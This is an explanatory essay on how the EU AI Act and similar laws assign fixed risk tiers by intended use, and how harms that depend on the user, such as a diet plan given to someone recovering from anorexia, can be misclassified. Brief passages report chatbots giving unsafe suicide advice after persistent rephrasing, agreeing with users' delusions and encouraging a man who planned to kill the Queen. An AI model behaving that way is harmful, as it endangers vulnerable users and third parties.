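# Fixed risk tiers in AI regulation and harms that depend on who the user is

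## How AI laws sort systems into risk tiers

Several laws on artificial intelligence sort AI systems into risk tiers, which are legal categories that determine a system's duties according to its presumed risk. The best known is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which assigns tiers mostly by what a system is for. Software that ranks job applicants carries heavy duties, while a spam filter carries almost none. Some harms, though, depend on who is using the system. Suppose two people ask a chatbot for a 1,200-calorie meal plan and get the same seven-day menu. One is on a diet under a doctor's supervision. The other is three months into recovery from anorexia and has not mentioned it. The menu is more dangerous for the second person, but the chatbot's tier is the same in both cases because its purpose is the same.

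Legislators use tiers partly to keep duties in proportion to risk. Most AI systems pose little or no risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, and auditing them all as strictly as software that guides a surgical robot would cost a great deal and protect hardly anyone. Tiers also let companies know their duties before sale, while they can still change the product. At that point there are no users to study, but the company's manuals and advertisements describe the planned use, and a regulator can read them too. Legislators therefore use use-case tiering, which assigns the tier by the system's intended purpose and field of use. In 2026, EU legislators rewrote the AI Act's definition of a "safety component" because the old wording was too unclear for providers to work out whether their systems counted, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*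 (2026).

### The categories of the EU AI Act

The Commission, the EU's executive, describes the Act as a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. Article 5 prohibits nine practices as unacceptable, including social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, reading the emotions of employees or pupils, and exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The newest prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented.

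Article 6 of the Act provides two routes into the next tier, high-risk systems. The first covers products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass an outside body's assessment before sale. The second route covers uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas according to the law firm Arthur Cox: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system qualifies by this route only if it matches a listed use within one of these areas, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or rating creditworthiness.

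When a system matches, its provider (the company or body that puts it on the market under its own name) takes on many duties. These include running a risk-management system, meeting quality criteria for training data, keeping technical documentation and monitoring the product after sale.

Article 50 imposes lighter transparency duties. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine, and providers of image, audio, video and text generators must mark the output as artificial. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission published guidelines on them less than two weeks before that date (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). All other systems fall into the bottom level, which a diagram in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) labels "not regulated". That label is slightly too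 strong, because every provider has a loose duty to support its staff's understanding of AI. General-purpose AI models, the large models underneath most chatbots, have separate rules, with duties that depend on the model's capabilities.

The pyramid is misleading in one respect, because a system can belong to several levels at once and must then meet the duties of each. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, treats it as high-risk under Annex III elsewhere, and requires deployers to inform the people exposed to it. A chatbot that screens job applicants would have transparency duties because it is a chatbot and high-risk duties because it screens applicants. A system can also be high-risk under both annexes, in which case its provider generally follows the assessment procedure of the product law. Other legislation applies as well.

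### How risk and intended purpose fix the tier

*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, which contains the definitions behind the tiers, defines risk as the probability that a harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. It doesn't specify whose harm counts. If the chance that a reply hurts a user is one in a million for most users and one in fifty for a few, the definition doesn't specify whether to average the two, add them up or use the higher one.

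A system's intended purpose is the use that the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, including the specific context and conditions of use.

These two definitions apply at different stages. Legislators weighed risk when they drew up the lists, judging, for example, that sorting job applicants was dangerous enough to deserve the high-risk duties. A provider usually finds its tier by comparing its system's intended purpose with the lists, without reassessing the risk. A match normally settles the matter, though Article 6(3) allows exceptions. An individual system's tier therefore mostly reflects legislators' judgment of the probability and severity of harm from a type of use, which they may have made before the system existed.

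A system's intended purpose can still specify its users, because the "context and conditions of use" may include them. For example, the intended purpose of a reading tutor sold for ten-year-olds includes its users' age. But this changes the system's tier only if an entry on the lists depends on age.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) tries to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk tier by understating a system's uses in its manual. If a provider presents a system as useful for nearly everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose, and the system is high-risk. This applies in particular when the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service doesn't change the classification if the provider's advertising or examples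 promote that use.

That reading makes purpose harder to game, but the test is still about uses. So is the Act's notion of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which covers predictable behaviour outside the intended purpose. The person recovering from anorexia who asks a general chatbot for a meal plan is not misusing it, because answering such requests is the sort of thing it is for.

EU legislators can look beyond a system's intended purpose. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744)'s ban on intimate imagery covers systems whose purpose is to make such images, as well as systems that make them as a foreseeable and reproducible outcome because they lack adequate safeguards. Under the regulation's new rules on safety components, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies even if its provider meant it only for convenience or efficiency. Both tests depend on what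 a system does or might do, regardless of who is using it.

### Where the Act mentions vulnerable people

It would be wrong to conclude that the drafters forgot about vulnerable people. Galli and Novelli (2024), in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, counted 19 mentions of vulnerability, 12 of them in the recitals (the explanatory preamble) and 7 in the binding text. They found no definition of the term. The binding provisions they identify are these:

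| Provision | Content | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(b) | Bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Any AI system |
| Article 7(2)(h) | The Commission must weigh people's vulnerable position when it considers adding a use to Annex III | Types of use within the eight areas |
| Article 9(9) | Providers must consider the impact on minors and other vulnerable groups | High-risk systems only |
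| Article 60(4)(g) | Testers must protect subjects who are vulnerable because of age or disability | High-risk systems in real-world tests |
| Article 79(2) | Market surveillance authorities must pay particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups | Systems that present a risk |
| Article 95 | The AI Office and member states encourage codes of conduct on preventing harm to vulnerable people | Whoever adopts a code voluntarily |

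Article 5(1)(b) is the strongest of these. It applies whatever the tier, and it covers harmful effects as well as harmful aims. However, its conditions are demanding. The system must exploit a person's vulnerability, materially distort their behaviour, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. It is doubtful that a chatbot "exploits" a vulnerability when it gives everyone the same menu.

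The law also covers only a few sources of vulnerability, and Galli and Novelli read the list as exhaustive. It takes its definition of disability from an EU accessibility directive, which covers long-term impairments. The preamble gives only two examples of a "specific social or economic situation": extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. It is unclear whether a month of acute grief would qualify. Galli and Novelli raise the same doubt about other passing states, such as temporary unemployment or a short financial crisis. They propose treating a person's interaction with an AI system as itself a "specific social situation". That would widen the ban considerably, and the wording does not require it.

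Article 7 operates further upstream, on the lists themselves. When the Commission considers a new entry for Annex III, the criteria in the European Union's *Article 7* include three that bear on who gets hurt:

- whether the harm could fall disproportionately on one group;
- how far people depend on the system's outcome, particularly where they cannot reasonably opt out;
- whether there is an imbalance of power, or people are in a vulnerable position towards the deployer (the organisation using the system), for instance because of their status, knowledge, circumstances or age.

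These are sensible criteria for people about whom an institution makes decisions, such as asylum seekers and benefits claimants. They fit chatbot users less well, since nobody is deciding anything about those users. The Commission can use the criteria only to add uses within the eight existing areas.

The remaining provision, Article 9(9), comes closest to what the meal-plan case seems to call for, but it applies only after a system's intended purpose has placed it in the high-risk tier. It requires providers to consider minors and other vulnerable groups as part of the risk-management system, which is mandatory only for high-risk systems. A tool that scores school exams is high-risk, so its provider must consider minors. The provider of a general chatbot that the same pupils use has no such duty unless the chatbot's intended purpose has already made it high-risk. Yet a provider might discover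 through this analysis that some users face far more danger than the rest, which would be useful to know before choosing the tier.

Article 27 follows the same order. It requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before deployment, but only from certain deployers of Annex III systems (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Of the measures in the table, only the ban, market surveillance and the voluntary codes apply below the high-risk tier.

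There is a decent defence of this arrangement. Studying subgroups of users costs money, and the tiers would lose much of their point if every provider had to do it for every system. Legislators could also say they considered vulnerability when they chose the listed uses, and Galli and Novelli themselves describe vulnerability as an amplifier of risk in the Act's design. The defence is much weaker, though, if much of the danger to vulnerable users comes from systems that the lists miss because their purposes look harmless.

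### Application dates and the draft guidelines

The high-risk duties, including Article 9(9), do not yet apply. The first eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and most of the remaining rules since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the systems' output.

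The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

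Legislators blamed the delay on missing technical standards and on slow preparation by member states. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research.

The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were also late. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the draft came out on 19 May, with a consultation until 23 July and a final version due by the end of the year. As of early December 2026, the guidelines still appear to be a draft. Neither the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), which covers the 18 November meeting, nor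 Uuk's newsletter of 24 November mentions a final text. The final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The compliance firm Secure Privacy nonetheless expects market surveillance authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it will need a well-documented reason.

### Other laws that tier by use

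Some laws outside Europe also sort AI systems into tiers by use. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places heavier duties on "high-impact" AI, a category that depends on fields of use such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Colorado's 2024 AI Act similarly classed a system as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about such things as a person's job, schooling, loan, housing or insurance. The legislature has reopened the law since then, beginning with a postponement in 2025, so the 2024 text illustrates this approach but is not a reliable guide to companies' current obligations in Colorado.

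## What it means for a harm to depend on the user

A risk tier can be accurate for an AI system's typical user and badly wrong for some others. Identifying these cases requires separating the danger that comes from the system from the danger that comes from the person. In the meal-plan example, the dieter and the person recovering from anorexia get the same menu, so any difference in its effect must come from them or their circumstances.

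A harm is user-dependent if the same system behaviour makes it much more likely or much more severe for some users than for others. Testing for this means comparing how dangerous the same behaviour is for different users.

### Effect modification

Epidemiologists speak of effect modification when the strength of an effect varies with some other characteristic of the person. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (Kowall, Stang and Rathmann, 2025) gives the example of sunlight, which is more likely to burn people with light skin than people with dark skin. It also gives figures from a Dutch study of heart attack patients. Patients with diabetes died more often than those without it, but the gap was 25.2 percentage points among patients who also had depression and 9.8 points among those without depression.

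VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, provides a formal definition. Let D₁ be the harm a person would suffer after receiving the menu, and D₀ the harm the same person would suffer otherwise. A characteristic Q, such as being in recovery from anorexia, modifies the menu's effect if

mean(D₁ | Q = yes) − mean(D₀ | Q = yes) ≠ mean(D₁ | Q = no) − mean(D₀ | Q = no)

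Each side is the extra harm that the menu causes within one group. The subtraction is needed because some people in recovery relapse whether or not they use a chatbot. "Otherwise" must also be defined, because if a refusal would have sent the user to a diet website with much the same menu, the chatbot's reply added little danger.

VanderWeele uses differences here, but one could also compare ratios, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose the risks of serious harm over a month were as follows (the figures are invented):

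| User | Risk without the menu | Risk with the menu | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dieter | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 points | 2.0 |
| Person in recovery | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1.5 |

The menu is worse for dieters when measured by the ratio, but 500 times worse for people in recovery when measured by the difference. Kowall and colleagues prefer differences for public health because differences give the number of extra people who fall ill, though they recommend reporting both. The difference is the better measure for a regulator who wants to prevent injuries.

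Some form of effect modification is also easy to find. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) write in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* that when the exposure and the characteristic both cause the outcome, effect modification always appears on at least one of the two scales. The definition of user-dependent harm therefore requires a large difference. Deciding how large takes judgment as well as statistics.

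Nobody can observe the same person on the same occasion both with and without the menu. Researchers therefore estimate effects for groups, even if one person's death prompted the study. The characteristic that defines a group doesn't have to cause the harm. In one of VanderWeele's examples, a drug's effect on blood pressure varies with hair colour because hair colour is a clue to the patient's genes, so dyeing the patient's hair would not change the drug's effect. A chatbot's effect could likewise vary with age because age is a rough sign of inexperience or impulsiveness. Age might still be useful for deciding whom to protect, but protecting only teenagers would leave out some inexperienced or impulsive adults and include some teenagers who are neither.

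### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster science offers another way to break danger into parts. A United Nations expert group defines disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. In a flood, the hazard is the water, and exposure is the people and buildings in its path. Vulnerability means the conditions that make them easier to harm, such as poor health or weak walls. Capacity means the strengths and resources that help people cope.

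For the meal plan, the hazard is the menu, and exposure is who receives such menus and how often. The history of anorexia is a vulnerability, and a doctor who sees the patient every week adds capacity. A harm is user-dependent when it varies greatly with vulnerability and capacity, even if hazard and exposure stay the same. A system's intended purpose indicates a good deal about the hazard and something about exposure, but usually very little about vulnerability or capacity.

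The flood analogy is imperfect because chatbot users, unlike people in a flood's path, shape the hazard through the messages they type. This makes it harder to hold the system's behaviour fixed.

### Harms that are easy to confuse with it

Malicious use, such as having a chatbot write scam emails, also depends on who the user is, but only because users want to do different things, and the victim is usually someone else. A harder case is a suicidal teenager who rephrases a request until the chatbot's safeguards fail. Chatbots have given unsafe advice on suicide after persistent prompting, according to *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027, in press). The same reply would probably do no harm to a crime novelist, so the harm depends on the user even if the provider calls it misuse. The teenager's persistence may affect who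 is to blame, but that is a separate question.

Some systems work worse for certain people. Galli and Novelli mention biometric systems that misidentify members of ethnic minorities because of biased training data. This harm isn't user-dependent, because the system behaves differently for different groups. Their example of a system that recommends expensive treatments without considering what patients can afford is less clear. Poorer patients go into debt or go without care. If everyone gets the same recommendation, this harm is user-dependent, although one could also call it bad performance for poor patients, and the best remedy may be to vary the recommendation.

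A chatbot that agrees with everything is even harder to assess, because users who make different claims get different replies. To tell whether the harm depends on the user, one has to compare how the same conversation affects different people. For example, if a chatbot agrees that the neighbours are spying, one would ask whether the exchange hurts a frightened user more than one who typed the claim as a joke.

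Heavier use increases exposure. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for six hours a day has more chances to come to harm than an equally robust person who talks to it for six minutes. Igelström and colleagues warn that when an exposure comes in several doses, a single estimate of its effect averages over all of them. A fair comparison therefore needs users with similar hours. Loneliness makes this difficult because it may both lengthen use and make each hour more dangerous. Only the extra danger per hour counts as user-dependent harm, though a regulator would have reason to worry about both effects.

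The most difficult case is a user who has changed through long use. Suppose a man with no history of mental illness talks to a companion app every night for six months and comes to rely on it. The company then changes the companion's personality, and he becomes depressed. Teo and colleagues describe real changes of this kind that left users distressed over what had happened to their "friends" and "lovers". VanderWeele's definition appears to exclude this man, because it requires that the characteristic not be an effect of the exposure, and his attachment is an effect of the app. Epidemiologists would call the attachment a mediator, a step on the causal path from exposure to harm. VanderWeele concedes that the requirement may not be strictly necessary, but notes that studies which group people by effects of the exposure tend to produce biased estimates.

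One solution is to divide the exposure in time. If the system behaviour is the update, the man's attachment came before it and can modify its effect. The same update would hardly trouble someone who installed the app yesterday. Medical researchers do something similar. *Matching with time-dependent treatments* describes a 2009 study that used liver patients' changing severity scores to distinguish those whom a transplant would harm from those it would help. The harm from the update therefore depends on the user, but the harm from the whole six months does so only if some people were much more prone to it from the start.

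Finally, AI systems can hurt people who never use them, such as a job applicant whom an employer's software rejects. Such harms are harder to classify when the danger to an outsider depends on the user. Teo and colleagues cite a chatbot that encouraged a man who wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Most users would have ignored the encouragement, so the danger to the Queen depended largely on who the user was, even though she was not a user herself. It makes sense to treat this as harm to a third party, because protections that rely on the user's cooperation, such as warnings, may do nothing for the victim. Any harm to the man himself would be user-dependent.

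### Three accounts of vulnerability

Vulnerability is a trait, temporary state or relationship that makes harm to a person more likely or more severe. The definition is broad because scholars disagree about where vulnerability comes from.

On the traditional account, vulnerability is a fixed trait of certain groups, such as children or people with disabilities. This suits legislation, since officials can check a person's age. But a group label hides differences between the group's members, a criticism that *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* collects from several authors. For example, two fifteen-year-olds may use the same chatbot, but one has attentive parents and the other has nobody to talk to.

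The bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed in 2009 that vulnerability be described in layers instead of labels. In her example, a woman is made vulnerable by living in a country that restricts women's reproductive rights, not by being a woman. Poverty and illiteracy would add further layers. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* explains that layers can overlap and that people can acquire and lose them one at a time. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* summarizes the layers as dispositions, which do damage only when something triggers them. In the meal-plan case, the menu is the trigger, the history of anorexia is one layer, and living alone might be another. If the patient moves in with a supportive sister, the layer of living alone disappears while the diagnosis stays the same.

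Luna's account fits chatbot users much better than a list of traits, because it can include temporary conditions such as a month of acute grief. But it is harder to write into law, because unlike a birth date, which is on a passport, the end of a marriage last week isn't recorded in any document.

Both accounts allow for people who are vulnerable before they use the product, but a more recent account holds that the product itself can make people vulnerable. *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) describes digital vulnerability as a universal susceptibility to power imbalances, which result from automated commerce, companies' data about consumers and the design of online marketplaces. Micklitz, a co-author of that paper, adds in *Digital and Financial Vulnerability in Payment Services* (2023) that the imbalance grows with time, because the longer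 people use an app, the more they trust it and the more the company knows about them. The company can use that position to find vulnerabilities, or even to evoke them.

Companion chatbots are the clearest example. According to *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), users come to rely on a companion through the work of shaping its personality and training its responses. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) puts more of the responsibility on providers, who design personas, introduce intimacy in stages and train for engagement. These choices foreseeably make users vulnerable, and providers keep the power to alter the companion afterwards.

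Galli and Novelli argue that the AI Act leaves out this kind of vulnerability. The Act covers unequal relationships, but in their view only ones that exist with or without AI. An asylum seeker, for example, depends on the border authority whether or not the authority uses software. They would add the vulnerability that arises from interacting with the system itself, which varies with the system's social purpose, setting, autonomy, mode of interaction and appearance. A therapy app that speaks with its user at home would then call for more caution than a text-based helpdesk at work.

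They acknowledge that the Act's ban on manipulation and its duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine address part of this problem. But Teo and colleagues point out that users form emotional bonds with chatbots they know to be artificial. Disclosure can change behaviour. Galli and Novelli cite research in which telling customers beforehand that they were dealing with a chatbot cut purchases by about 80%. However, results from sales conversations are a poor guide to how disclosure affects someone who has been attached to a chatbot for six months.

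### Vulnerabilities that emerge during use

Teo and colleagues argue that existing law protects people by group, capacity or context, and that each method requires lawmakers to know the vulnerability in advance. They call those that arise through continued interaction with a chatbot "emergent vulnerabilities". A user may neglect their own interests to look after a companion chatbot's supposed needs, or keep paying for a relationship they feel unable to give up. Private conversations with an agreeable chatbot can also become what the paper calls an "echo chamber of one". If such vulnerabilities develop differently in different people, legislators cannot write a complete list of them beforehand.

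This can be consistent with the claim that providers can foresee the vulnerability they create, because a company can predict that some users will become dependent without knowing which ones, much as a casino can. Legislators could therefore name dependence as a known danger and require providers to watch for it. Teo and colleagues' argument is stronger for kinds of vulnerability that nobody has noticed yet. It is unclear how common any of these vulnerabilities are. The paper relies heavily on user accounts, court cases and press reports, and calls for longitudinal research.

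### The average consumer and the vulnerable consumer

EU consumer law has long dealt with practices that affect some people more than others. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, courts normally judge an advertisement or sales technique by its likely effect on the average consumer, an imaginary person who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. If the practice is likely to distort the economic behaviour only of a clearly identifiable and particularly vulnerable group, courts instead consider the average member of that group. The group's vulnerability must come from mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader must have been able to foresee the effect.

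The two standards resemble the epidemiologists' averages, one taken across everybody and the other within a group. They show that a law can treat the same conduct differently depending on whom it affects.

They would be difficult to apply to the meal plan, however. The directive concerns economic decisions, such as whether to buy something, while the harm from the meal plan is medical. People recovering from anorexia might count as an identifiable group, and a provider could foresee that some would ask for diets. But the group's average member might be years into recovery and in much less danger than someone three months in. The man who grew attached to his companion app raises a different problem, because he belonged to no vulnerable group when he signed up.

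### If everyone is vulnerable

Helberger and colleagues' universal account of vulnerability avoids the need to identify a vulnerable group, but if every user is vulnerable, the concept does little to help a regulator decide which users need extra protection. Research ethicists encountered the same problem in disaster zones, where practically every possible participant is vulnerable. *Familiar ethical issues amplified*, a study of how research ethics committees think about disaster research, repeats a warning by Levine and colleagues that the concept becomes less useful when it applies to everyone.

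*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) gives the good reply that everyone is vulnerable, but some people are more vulnerable than others. Everyone can get sunburnt, for example, but it is still worth knowing who burns fastest. Luna's approach allows such comparisons because it assesses vulnerabilities by their seriousness and probability, as *Layered vulnerability and researchers' responsibilities* explains. The same two quantities define user-dependent harm.

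The reply keeps the concept usable but gives regulators more work. Besides naming the vulnerable groups, they have to measure how much the danger varies and decide where extra protection should begin. They may also need some protections for everybody if a product's design makes most of its users somewhat vulnerable. The OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) combines measures for specific groups with measures for all consumers.

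## How one tier for all users produces classification errors

People who face very different dangers from the same chatbot still share its tier. A critic of use-case tiering can argue from this that the tier must be wrong for some of them:

1. Legislators mean a tier to track risk.
2. Use-case tiering gives one tier to each intended purpose.
3. For some systems, the risk differs between users by more than the gap between tiers.
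4. So any single tier for such a system is wrong for some of its users.

The alleged error is misclassification, which means placing a system in a lower or higher tier than the tiering rule's own risk threshold implies for a given group of users. A tier that is too low leaves the group without protection that the rule would require at that level of risk. A tier that is too high imposes duties on the provider, and possibly restrictions on users, that the group's risk does not justify.

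The argument is close to valid, but the third premise is badly worded and the conclusion needs an extra assumption.

### Whether a tier tracks risk

The Act's text supports the first premise. Under Recital 26 of the preamble, the rules should fit "the intensity and scope of the risks" that AI systems can generate. Article 7 also sets a kind of threshold, allowing the Commission to add a use to Annex III only if its risk equals or exceeds that of the systems already listed there.

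A system's tier depends on more than risk, however. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue that the Act weighs possible harm against the system's legitimate purpose, and then weighs the benefit of regulating against the burden on companies and authorities. Their example is emotion recognition at work, which the Act generally bans but permits for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion is equally serious in both cases, but medical and safety uses have a better purpose.

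This complicates the premise but does not refute it, because the balance of risk and benefit can also vary with the user. The 1,200-calorie menu may do the dieter some good, but it would probably harm the person recovering from anorexia. A tier that matched the balance for one of them would be wrong for the other.

A more practical difficulty is that the threshold isn't quantified. Gasiola and colleagues found no method for calculating risk in the Commission's 2021 impact assessment or in its later guidelines. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), notes that the Act sets no numerical limits for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, and that deciding how much is acceptable requires political and ethical judgement. A critic therefore can't prove from the text alone that a system is in the wrong tier, and has to compare it with systems on the list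 or assume a threshold and see what follows.

### One tier for each purpose

The second premise describes how legislators have chosen to write the lists, and they could have written them differently. Gasiola and colleagues point out that an Annex III entry can specify who uses the system and who is subject to it, as well as its purpose. A use case could be defined as "companion chatbots for people under 18", for example. A company can also divide its users by selling separate products, such as a meal planner made for eating disorder clinics, which might get its own tier. The premise is strongest for products that serve everybody, such as general chatbots.

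A single tier can still allow different treatment for different users. Providers of high-risk systems must adapt their safeguards to the system's purpose and risks, and the European Commission's *Article 9* requires them to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. A provider could therefore set a separate threshold for vulnerable users within the high-risk tier.

### How large the difference has to be

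Experiments are needed to determine whether real AI systems satisfy the third premise, but its wording is also imprecise. Neighbouring tiers meet at a line, so there is no gap between them to exceed. The relevant condition is that some users are above the line while others are below it.

A large difference in risk between users doesn't cause a classification error if both risks fall on the same side of the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, users who face risks of 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100,000 are both below it, although one risk is a thousand times the other. A small difference can put users on opposite sides, as with risks of 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 11,000, but a difference that small doesn't justify redesigning a law.

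The original wording does work for a tier that has both a top and a bottom. For example, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats a yearly risk of death of up to about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, it treats anything above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. The top of the band in between is 100 times the bottom, so two people whose risks differ 200-fold cannot both belong in it. HSE calls these figures guidelines and warns against applying them rigidly.

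### The missing assumption

Even with that repair, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A defender of the Act could accept all three premises and reply that tiers classify systems, and that a tier is supposed to match the system's average risk, which it may do well. To conclude that the tier is wrong for people in recovery, the critic must also assume that a tier should fit the risk to each sizeable group of users, which the Act's definition of risk doesn't settle.

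So the dispute is largely about how to combine the risks of different people.

### An example with one million users

Suppose a chatbot has one million users, and a system belongs in the high-risk tier if the yearly risk of serious harm exceeds 1 in 10,000. All the figures are invented.

| Group | Users | Yearly risk per person | Expected harms per year | Risk compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
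| Most users | 980,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.8 | One tenth |
| Vulnerable users | 20,000 | 1 in 500 | 40 | 20 times |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | About 1 in 20,000 | 49.8 | One half |

The average risk is the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of the users multiplied by its risk:

average risk = Σ (share of group × risk of group) = (0.98 × 0.00001) + (0.02 × 0.002) = 0.0000498

The chatbot's average risk of harm is about 1 in 20,000, which puts it in the lower tier. But 2% of its users face a risk 20 times the threshold and suffer about 40 of the 50 harms, so the chatbot is under-classified for them.

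Because a small group has little effect on the average risk, the risk to these 20,000 people could rise to about 45 times the threshold before the average crossed it. The average also falls when lower-risk users join, even if the number of harms rises. If an advertising campaign brought in another million people at the lower risk, yearly harms would rise from 50 to 60, but the average risk would fall to about 1 in 33,000.

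The opposite error appears if the share of vulnerable users grows. When they make up about 4.5% of users, the average risk reaches the threshold, and beyond that the whole system moves up a tier. The remaining 95% or so still face only a tenth of the threshold risk, so the system is over-classified for them. Whether a vulnerable person gets the higher tier's protection thus depends on how many similar people use the same product.

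If the high-risk duties halved everybody's risk, they would prevent about 25 harms a year, 20 of them among the vulnerable users. The burden on the other 98% depends on the kind of duty. Technical documentation costs a provider much the same whether the chatbot has 20,000 users or a million, and a dieter never notices it. If the provider instead stops the chatbot from discussing calories at all, every dieter loses something useful. The objection to over-classification is therefore much stronger against measures that change the product for everyone, or that are so expensive that the provider withdraws it.

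### Choosing the unit of risk

The table counts harms per person per year, and this choice of unit also affects how large the risk looks. Gasiola and colleagues show that the probability of harm depends on which event one considers. The chance that a single exchange hurts somebody may be tiny even when the chance that some exchange does so during the year is high. If each vulnerable user in the example sends 2,000 messages a year, their risk of 1 in 500 a year is only about 1 in a million per message. A provider could truthfully quote the per-message figure, which would sound reassuring even for the users at most risk.

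Small trials make the problem worse. If the provider followed 1,000 typical users for a year, about 20 of them would be vulnerable, and there would be a 95% chance of observing no serious harm. A strict frequentist estimate, which is based on observed frequencies, would then put the risk at zero. Gasiola and colleagues warn that providers can therefore benefit from collecting little data, and they call such convenient choices of method "risk hacking".

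They also doubt that the Act relies on averages. They think legislators considered the severity of harm first and its probability second. If the harm were death, this would favour the small group, because the system would attract scrutiny before safe users could dilute the figure. But Article 6(3) makes probability matter again by letting a provider take a system off the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk. The provider makes that assessment itself, and the Act supplies no general criteria for it. A provider in the example's position would have a strong incentive to cite the figure of 1 in 20,000.

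### Averages, totals and the worst-off group

A regulator could also set a threshold for the total number of harms. If the limit were 25 serious harms a year, the chatbot in the example would be high-risk, since it causes about 50. Article 7 partly supports this approach by requiring the Commission to consider how widely people use a system and whether it can affect many of them. HSE also accepts that a low risk to each individual can add up to a total that society will not tolerate.

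Totals depend heavily on popularity, though. A competitor with 100,000 users and the same mix of people would cause about five harms a year and stay in the lower tier, although it is just as dangerous to each user. An app with 100 million users who each faced a 1-in-a-million risk would cause 100 harms and be high-risk. Counting total harms puts the example's chatbot in the higher tier, but the count doesn't distinguish the vulnerable group from other users.

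A threshold for the worst-off group would make the chatbot high-risk because 20,000 people face a risk of 1 in 500, however safe it is for everyone else. Regulators of physical hazards already use similar tests. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance on how far operators of hazardous sites must reduce risks, assessments of individual risk should consider hypothetical people at greatest risk.

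British gas safety shows why an average may not be enough. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from gas was 1 in 1,510,000 across the whole population, well within HSE's "broadly acceptable" range. But some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. The average concealed this risk as it can conceal user-dependent harm, although strictly the tenants were at greater risk because their appliances were more dangerous, not because of who they were. HSE responded with enforcement and targeted publicity, without treating every gas cooker in the country as a high-risk product.

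A worst-off test is difficult to apply because the regulator must decide what counts as a group. Suppose 39 of the 40 harms among the vulnerable users fell on 1,000 people who had recently relapsed. Their risk would be about 1 in 26. The other 19,000 would face a risk of 1 in 19,000, which is below the threshold, so the 1 in 500 figure would itself be a misleading average. A regulator who keeps dividing groups will eventually find a few people for whom almost any product is dangerous. HSE reports a similar criticism, that rules guaranteeing everyone a minimum of protection can in practice rest on unrealistic worst cases and produce benefits at disproportionate cost. A workable test would need a minimum group size and a way to identify the group's members.

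Regulators can also combine tests. In a rule on benzene, a carcinogenic air pollutant, the US Environmental Protection Agency sought to keep as many people as possible below a lifetime risk of about 1 in 1 million, and to cap the risk of the most exposed at about 1 in 10,000 (EPA, 1989). The cap prevents low risk for many people from offsetting high risk for a few. Since these are lifetime risks, they are far stricter than the yearly threshold in the example.

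No calculation can show which of these tests is correct, because the disagreement is about fairness. HSE distinguishes an equity-based criterion, which gives every individual a right to some level of protection, from a utility-based one, which compares the benefits of a safety measure with its costs. In 2001 it valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million for such comparisons. If the harms in the example were deaths, duties that prevented 25 a year would pass a simple utility test at any cost up to £25 million a year, whether or not the people saved were vulnerable. That result would be irrelevant to someone who thinks nobody should face a risk of 1 in 500 for other people's convenience. HSE acknowledges that the boundaries of tolerable risk reflect the values of the people it consults.

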